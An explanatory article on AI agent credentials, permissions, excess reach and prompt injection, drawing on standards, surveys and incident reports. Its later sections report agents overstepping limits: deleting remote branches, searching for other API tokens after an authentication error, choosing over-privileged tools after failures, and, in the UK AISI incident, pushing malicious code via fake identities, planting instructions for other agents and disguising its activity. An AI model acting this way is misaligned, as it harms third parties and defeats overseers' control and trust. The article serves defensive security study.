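# What an AI agent can reach once it is trusted: credentials, permissions and prompt injection

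## How an AI agent gets access to systems

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Companies use agents to write and deploy software, manage calendars and sort through security alerts. Most of this work requires credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

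Security engineers have long managed credentials for people and for ordinary programs. Agents fit neither group well, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do. In February 2026, the US standards body NIST asked companies how they tell agents from people and how they decide what an agent may do (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It also asked how to set permissions for software whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

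### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
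2. The model processes the prompt and generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first request consists of the shell tool's name, a command that prints the README, and the folder to run it in. Codex runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt. A single turn can include hundreds of these tool calls.

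The model opens files and contacts servers only through the harness, which has whatever permissions the operating system gives it. The software that executes the model's calls can therefore enforce limits on the agent that no wording of the model's output can change.

The user's request and the tool results also end up in the same prompt. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) to show how much weight it should have, but the model has learned to follow this ranking and can fail to do so. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls such rankings "probabilistic at best" as a way to contain outside instructions.

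### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A developer might open a terminal on a work laptop, start a coding agent in a project folder and ask it to fix a failing test. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* uses nearly the same request as its example. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

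Nothing in that sequence obviously calls for a password. Yet the agent's reach, meaning everything it can affect with its permissions, extends well past the test. On terminal access Anthropic is blunt: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, makes the same point about coding agents on laptops generally: the agent has no account of its own and runs as the user. On this developer's laptop, that puts the following within reach:

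- **Files:** the project's source code and tests, its change history, the instruction files that the agent loads at startup, and any other file the developer's account can open.
- **Keys:** a settings file with database passwords, the private key for logging in to servers, a token for uploading code, another for publishing packages, and the cloud session that the developer opened that morning.
- **Services:** the code-hosting site, the issue tracker, the deployment system, the cloud account, the company's internal network, and anything the developer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

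Approval prompts and sandboxes can shorten this list. A sandbox is an environment, enforced outside the model, that restricts access to files, processes and the network. Without these controls, an agent using the developer's login can reach everything on the list.

An agent can start using a login that nobody gave it. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details about the company's setup on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, so it used the session the engineer had already opened from the command line. This is a single anecdote from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but it requires nothing unusual. Command-line tools commonly save a login so the user doesn't have to sign in again, and other programs running under the same account can then use it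 too.

### From login to action

Authentication checks who or what is making a request. Authorization decides whether that requester may perform a given action on a given resource. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures each protected object behind a wall, with a guard at the only door. The guard has to know who may enter, and visitors need a reliable way to identify themselves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, restates the guard's question for agents as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Authentication alone can't answer that question, because it only establishes who is involved.

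Suppose the failing test's error message includes a ticket number, and the agent looks up the ticket in the company's issue tracker. The tracker uses OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The developer signs in with a password and a second factor, and the company's authorization server checks both.
2. The developer approves a connection between the agent and the tracker. The authorization server issues an access token, which the agent's software stores.
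3. Later, the model outputs a request to read the ticket. The harness sends the request to the tracker with the token attached.
4. The tracker checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and issued for this tracker.
5. The tracker decides whether the token permits reading this ticket.
6. The tracker returns the ticket, and the harness adds its text to the prompt.

Authentication ends once the tracker has accepted the token as valid. The decision about the ticket is authorization, and it relies on what the token contains. Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, sets out a standard layout for one widely used kind of token:

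| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| `iss` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | The user, or the client application if no user was involved |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token |
| `client_id` | The software that requested the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for the token |
| `scope` | The permissions, as a list of short labels |

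The sample token in Bertocci's standard has the scope "openid profile reademail" and lasts about eight months. It's only an illustration, but a real token with those dates would stay valid long after any test fix was finished. A service must reject a token with the wrong issuer, the wrong audience, a bad signature or a past expiry date. If the token passes those checks, the service decides whether "the current call should be authorized or rejected", and Bertocci leaves the method to each service.

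A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, and in practice scopes are coarse. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant or how many calls are allowed. A similar scope on the tracker would let the agent read the ticket it needs and every other ticket the developer can see. Many keys on the laptop offer even less control. A static API key works for anyone who holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from malware that copied the key.

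Surapani and colleagues also insist that systems should treat a model's choice to call a tool only as an input to an authorization decision, not as the decision itself. In the issue tracker example, the developer asked for a working test, the model requested a ticket, and the tracker confirmed that the token was valid and had the right scope. Nobody checked whether fixing the test required that ticket. The request was harmless, but a request for an unrelated, confidential ticket would have passed the same checks.

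### Three identities and what they leave in the log

An audit log is a service's record of who did what, and when. Suppose a ticket disappeared from the tracker at 15:40, while the agent was running. The identity the agent was using determines what an investigator can learn from the log.

| Arrangement | Identity in the log | What an investigator can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent runs as the user | The developer | Whose access it was, but often not whether the developer or the agent acted |
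| The agent uses a shared service account | The account | That someone or something with the account's key acted |
| The agent has its own identity | The agent and, with delegation, the developer | Which agent acted, and for whom |

On a laptop, an agent usually runs as the user. South warns that services often log an agent's calls in the same form as the user's own, which leaves a gap in accountability. The `client_id` field can help tell them apart if the agent's software obtained its own token and the service records the field. But if the agent uses an existing command-line session, the token carries the command-line tool's identifier instead of the agent's.

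A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It keeps the agent's actions separate from the developer's, and an administrator can give it fewer permissions than any employee has. The problems usually come from how companies manage these accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes long-lived credentials that developers create and put in configuration files, with standing permissions that nobody reviews. Agents make these practices riskier because they choose actions at run time based on inputs the developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. If several agents and scripts share one key, their actions all appear under one name in the log.

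For an agent with its own identity, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a cryptographic identity that is valid for minutes and renewed automatically. It also recommends a delegation, which authorizes the agent to act for a named person on a named task, with specified tools, a budget and an expiry time. A service can then log both the person and the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes identities that last for a single task or session. An investigator could use such an identity to pick out everything the agent did during the test fix.

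A separate identity also lets administrators write rules specifically for the agent. Heaton reports that when Tailscale, a maker of private-network software, connected OpenAI's cloud coding agent to a company network, it found that the agent could reach nearly everything on the network by default. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own labelled identity, so that it follows rules written for it instead of inheriting the access of whoever created its key.

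I would expect most organizations to find this harder than it sounds.

 

Frameworks such as SPIFFE, which give running programs cryptographic identities, depend on control of the machines involved. South notes that this control ends at the organization's boundary, while agents often work across it, and that vendors are building agent identity products with limited interoperability. There is more agreement about the goal, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls traceable identity, the ability to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity center has released a summary of the comments on its February questions and still takes feedback on a rolling basis. In a post that draws on those comments, NIST says identity systems have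 had many of these problems for decades.

### After the login checks

Logging an agent's actions under a clear name helps people reconstruct how harm happened, but it doesn't prevent the harm. A properly identified agent can still misuse permissions that are too broad.

The classic remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program or user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it in 1975 in what became the standard wording. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even where there is no attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues apply it to an agent asked to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent may open that issue and write in the comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. A phone app does a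 fixed set of things, so its maker can settle its permissions before anyone installs it, but the permissions an agent should have depend on the user's latest request and can change with the next one. Any access beyond what the task needs is excess reach, and an agent on the developer's laptop has a great deal of it.

Prompt injection means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows someone else's instructions. It is possible because tool results enter the same prompt as the user's request. On the developer's laptop, the text could be in the ticket, an error message or the documentation of a package the project uses. The attacker needs no password because the agent acts with the developer's access. Designers can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, because acting on it is sometimes useful. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarizing an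 issue discovers that the issue depends on another and summarizes both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

Excess reach and prompt injection can both lead to harm even when every login check works as designed: the password is correct, the token is genuine and its scope covers the request. Companies face a similar problem with employees, who also do damage with legitimate access, either by mistake or under someone's influence. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Amanda Walker, speaking at the software conference in November 2026, described agents as an insider-risk problem at machine speed.

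## The access an agent has and the access its task needs

An agent's excess reach is everything it can affect beyond what its task requires. A permissions page is usually not enough to measure this, because it lists only the access somebody granted. The agent may be able to reach far more, and the page doesn't show what the task requires.

### Four sets of access

The developer who asked a coding agent to fix a failing test has, knowingly or not, set up four different sets of access:

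- Granted access is what someone deliberately gave the agent, such as a token for the company's code-hosting site.
- Reachable access is everything the agent can affect, including through further credentials it can find.
- Needed access is the smallest set with which the agent can finish the task.
- Intended access is what the developer meant to allow.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as the operations it can carry out on each resource at a given moment, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. This authority can grow without anyone changing a permission. For example, if a developer saves a key in a file for a script, any agent that can read the file can use the key. Okta, which sells identity software, found in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* that the most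 common ways of connecting agents to business applications, code repositories and databases expose highly privileged secrets.

Excess reach is the access an agent can reach but its task does not need, or R \ N if R is the reachable set and N the needed set. The opposite difference, N \ R, is access the task needs but the agent lacks. People notice missing access quickly because the agent gets stuck or asks for more. Excess access produces no error message, and the task still succeeds. This was true before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged.

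A task can need more or less access than people intend the agent to have. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that discovers a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that processing can continue. The payment system may accept both the vendor and the amount, and the remaining invoices may depend on the renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. In the failing test example, the developer may be happy for the agent to read the whole repository, although the fix needs only three files.

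The access a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. Suppose the test fails because someone renamed a database column. The agent could find the new name in the repository or look it up in the production database, and only the second method needs database access. Parkinson and colleagues note that models often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

Needed access is a more practical baseline than the user's intentions. Engineers can at least estimate it from a task description before the agent starts, using methods that range from fixed rules to a model's prediction. Intentions are harder to determine, since a user may have no view on renewing a subscription until somebody asks. But an agent with only the access it needs can still do something its user never wanted. For example, an agent that processes invoices could sign a subscription renewal using only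 the access that processing requires.

### Excess reach on the laptop

The laptop's connections form a graph, with a point for the agent, for each credential and for each resource. An arrow means that one point gives access to the next. To find the reachable set, start at the agent, follow every arrow, and continue from each new point until the arrows lead nowhere new. Suppose this laptop has two paths:

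```
agent → organization-wide token → 40 repositories
agent → key in a local file → deployment service → production database
```

The agent can reach 42 remote resources: 40 repositories, one deployment service and one database. This count leaves out the laptop's own files and the credentials themselves. Fixing the test requires one repository, so the other 41 resources are excess.

| Token | Key in local file | Reachable | Needed | Excess |
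| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organization-wide | Readable | 42 | 1 | 41 |
| Organization-wide | Removed | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| One repository | Readable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One repository | Removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Narrowing the token removes 39 resources from the agent's reach. Taking away the key removes only two, but one of them is the production database. Nobody granted the agent access to either, so a review of its granted permissions would miss both. The agent can affect the database without seeing its password, because the deployment service can log in with its own password and anyone who can direct the service can affect the database through it.

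If the developer needs the key for releases, they can move it to a place that the agent's process cannot read. A real laptop would have more arrows than this one. If a settings file with the database password stayed readable, the last row would show an excess of one.

The zero in that row applies to only one task. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant first summarizes a repository's open issues, which requires read access. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A token that grants only the read access needed for the first task would not let the assistant complete the second.

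### What a count leaves out

A simple count of the resources an agent can reach but doesn't need is a poor measure of risk when some are much more sensitive than others. It would make 39 unneeded repositories 39 times as bad as one unneeded production database, even if the database holds every customer's records and most of the repositories hold old internal tools.

One problem with the count is that it treats access to a resource as all or nothing. In the issue-summary example, the user connects the assistant to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository the user can open. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It needs only two read-only tools in a single repository, so most of what it can do even in that repository is excess. The same could be true in the last row of the laptop table, since a token for one repository may include permission to delete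 it.

Weighting access by type helps somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. On the laptop, read access to 39 unneeded repositories would then score 39 and administering the production database would score 9, so the repositories would still look worse. Parkinson and colleagues did not intend the weights to estimate loss, and they deliberately left out confidentiality, so reading a public manual and reading a payroll file both score 1. They account for sensitive data separately, with a multiplier that rises as an agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of access.

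Some effects are also harder to undo than others. A bad edit to a repository is usually easy to reverse because the version history keeps the earlier text. Recovering a deleted database depends on backups. A published package or a leaked customer list may have been copied before anyone withdraws it. An agent that only reads data can therefore still cause permanent damage if the data gets out.

OpenAI suggests assessing what an agent can reach, what harm is still possible with controls in place, and the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Its example is an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they could still leave through another permitted route.

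Permissions can also be too broad in how much they let an agent do. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a blog post for the security vendor Cequence, describes a customer-support agent whose job includes looking up records and issuing refunds. The same permissions on the same systems would let it download thousands of records or issue hundreds of refunds, which is not part of its job. A list of allowed operations cannot rule this out unless it also sets limits on number or amount.

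### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

Security teams often discuss excess access as "excessive agency". The term comes from a list of risks in language-model applications published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines it as a vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. The definition applies whatever caused the output, so it covers a model's own mistakes as well as prompt injection. The entry names three root causes.

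An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools, or functions within tools, that its job does not require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may install an extension that can also modify and delete them. Sometimes a developer tries a tool during development, switches to a better one and never removes the first.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than its task requires. A tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Another might fetch one user's files through an account that can open every user's files.

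An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without an independent check, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Adding a confirmation step does not change the agent's tools or permissions, but it prevents the agent from deleting the documents without approval.

OWASP applies all three to an assistant that summarizes a person's email. The extension the developer chose can also send mail. An attacker sends the person a message that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by using an extension that can only read mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only permission, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would only reduce the damage.

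These remedies are less interchangeable on a laptop. A read-only extension protects the mailbox only if the agent has no other way to use the mailbox credential. An agent with a shell may find that credential in a file and contact the mail service directly. If the credential itself is read-only, the mail service will refuse to send mail whichever program makes the request. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell where possible, but coding agents depend on the shell for much of their work, so limiting them depends more on permissions and independent checks.

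Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this gap to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. By contrast, Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record match most clearly, in OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026).

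### What telemetry and surveys show

Figures from real companies are harder to interpret than the laptop example, and most come from firms that sell a remedy. Trent (2026) reports in *One Prompt, Ten Commands* that Phantom Labs, the research team of the security vendor BeyondTrust, analyzed coding agents on customers' computers. Over four weeks, the agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or about 9.7 commands per prompt. Trent does not say how many customers or machines the analysis covered.

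The average counts commands that agents requested, some of which may never have run. It also doesn't show whether each command was necessary. Even a simple test fix can take several commands, all within the task. But the average does show that a person who writes one prompt is unlikely to have considered each resulting command.

BeyondTrust also found that 85% of the coding-agent users it observed had at least one MCP server configured, and those users had 4.35 on average. Each server can connect the agent to systems beyond the laptop. At one mid-sized company, users who had installed skills (packages of instructions, and often code, for an agent) typically had about two dozen. At least one in seven of those skills was used during the observation period. Some of the rest may be excess functionality, though a skill that nobody used one month could be needed the next.

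Surveys include more direct questions about agents that went too far. The most widely reported is *Agents Without Guardrails*, published in August 2026 by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). EMA prepared it for Cequence, the vendor behind Dasher's post of the same name. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample as 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. IT help desks were a more common use (56.4%) than software development (37.6%), according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

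According to TechInformed, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted "outside its intended scope or authorized access", with 29% reporting measurable impact and 36% a near miss. An agent can leave its intended scope while using permissions it properly holds, like the invoice agent renewing a subscription, whereas exceeding its authorized access means getting past a permission check or using a credential that nobody meant it to have. The report doesn't break down the impacts by type or severity.

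The 65% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show the rate per agent or per task. A company with one minor incident in thousands of tasks counts the same as one with weekly failures. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. The answers also depend on what respondents had noticed. Since 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, some of the third who knew of no such action may have missed one.

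The same survey contains better evidence of excess access. While 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said new agents received only the access their task required. So at least 61% were confident without reporting that new agents were limited in this way. Some may trim access later, but 38% described broad standing access with periodic reviews.

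Cequence's release also says that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned", and that many left live credentials behind. According to TechInformed, however, the survey asked what had happened to most of the pilots that never reached production. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, and the share of all pilots could be quite different. The concern about credentials is still sound, because an abandoned agent has no task and any access it keeps is excess.

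Other surveys give different totals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a study commissioned by Zenity, found that agents had exceeded their scope at 53% of organizations. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security article, describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, but its introduction doesn't say who ran or paid for the survey. Three in four respondents had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, a much broader category than agents exceeding their scope. About a quarter reported each of three more specific problems: an agent connected to a system without security approval, got into data it should not have seen, or started an action that nobody had approved. These groups may overlap, so adding the shares could overstate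 the total.

Most respondents in that survey considered restricting AI's access more important than forecasting every possible attack. But when they named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last. Zorz quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells software for containing breaches, on the reason. He says teams find it hard to define a new agent's permissions and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they plan to restrict access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

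## Harmful actions by a trusted agent when no one attacks it

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations (scripted changes to a database's structure) on a production database. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its coding agent, attributes all three to the model taking initiative the user did not intend.

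### Anthropic's four causes

The post gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it, but goes further than the user would approve.
- An honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection, in which planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
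- A misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models of this kind in practice. It had real examples of overeager behavior and honest mistakes, which can be hard to tell apart.

In the branch example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent was overeager if it knew that and deleted the remote branches to be thorough, but it misunderstood the request if it thought remote branches were included. The commands would look the same in either case.

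Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Picking the wrong job would be a mistake. The agent was also overeager, because it acted on a guess instead of asking, even though the job might belong to a colleague.

In the clearest case of overeager behavior, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and started searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. It didn't need to misunderstand anything to do this. A forgotten key may be harmless until an agent has a reason to look for it, and here an ordinary error was enough. Text planted by an attacker could prompt the same search, so investigators would need to see what the agent had read as well as what commands it ran.

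Whether an overeager agent counts as misaligned depends on the definition. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its assigned exercise, and in some cases the models tried to stop, so the incidents don't fit the earlier post's description of a misaligned model. But Anthropic used a broader definition in the review and classed two of the models' tendencies as misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, which meant reading evidence selectively in favor of carrying on.

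The review also contains a useful way to test whether a mistake is honest, by changing the evidence, rerunning the model and seeing whether its behavior changes. All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if a wrong assumption about authority was part of the cause.

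Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

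### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use more access than they need, which a log of incidents can't show. It tests 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record a new manager for an employee. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and audit log. One of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the employee database, and another updates every company directory using master credentials.

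To call the choice of a powerful tool needless, the researchers had to confirm that the weaker tools could do the job. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient on its own, and the researchers kept a tool only if both models agreed that it was. Two human reviewers then checked each scenario, and a third helped settle disagreements. They discarded any scenario where an ordinary tool was insufficient or a powerful tool could do something the others could not.

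The simulation also made the ordinary tools fail at first, with temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The agent had five turns in which to retry, switch tools or stop. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while a less privileged one that could do the job remained untried.

Six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Such choices became much more common after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Anthropic's log has a similar case, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped verification.

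The measure leaves out some needless choices. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, it can use a powerful one without adding to the count, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and counted these later choices too. The results for the five larger models, with no special instructions, were:

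| Model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed with ordinary tools only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column and the least restrained in the second. An agent can't know that a second attempt will succeed, so moving on after three failures is easier to defend than after one. But the agent in the personnel example gets an error message that the service is temporarily unavailable for maintenance, which is a good reason to try again or tell the user.

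Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of tasks by any means, so a company that judged agents only on completion would rank it last in this group.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably prevent over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A request to update an employee's manager is harmless, so a model that has learned to spot harmful requests has no reason to refuse it.

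Both studies used older models and simulated tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do in real work. Real tasks also rarely come with six interchangeable tools. The comparison between conditions is more informative. In the rerun, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, and in 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

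### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated networks built for cybersecurity exercises. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents responded to a difficult task by taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

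AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the number of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better basis for comparing the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%).

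AISI deliberately made the test conditions permissive. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. AISI says this combination does not reflect how the public accesses these models.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by inserting malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project. It submitted the code as a proposed change and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions for other people's coding agents. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

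A human maintainer refused the change. The person who suspected malware had opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to, according to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who describes a diagram from AISI's technical report. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

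The unsanctioned behavior began on 25 July, but no system was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring detected the behavior on 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's explanations for the behavior include the difficulty of the exercise and an error in the prompt that, in some runs, made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and ran without classifiers. AISI, which had chosen those conditions, said it had not anticipated behavior of this extent and severity.

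### Authority failure and containment failure

An authority failure occurs when an agent uses its permitted capabilities for something outside its assignment, whereas a containment failure occurs when it defeats a barrier meant to hold it, such as a sandbox. The AISI incident was mainly an authority failure, because the agents reached the internet through a connection AISI had opened for them, and AISI says none tried to break out of the sandbox.

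The agent did use Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, but those restrictions were meant to protect GitHub, not to contain the agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in six of eight other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that no agent attacked its systems, unless AISI did not count password guessing as an attack.

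A barrier can also be missing because of a setup mistake. In the four incidents from Anthropic's September review, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The consequences were worse than in AISI's case. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

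The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Closing the unintended connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. A stronger sandbox with the same internet access would have done little for AISI, because its operators had configured the sandbox to allow that access. AISI instead had to reconsider what it allowed. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. The coding agent with an organization-wide token is similar, since every system on the laptop may be working as configured.

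Severe cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. Internet access was usually unexpected in the settings searched, so the results don't show how often severe incidents occur when users deliberately connect agents to the internet and to company systems.

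### Can an action be unauthorized if no rule forbade it?

AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid deceiving them. It explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes from the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

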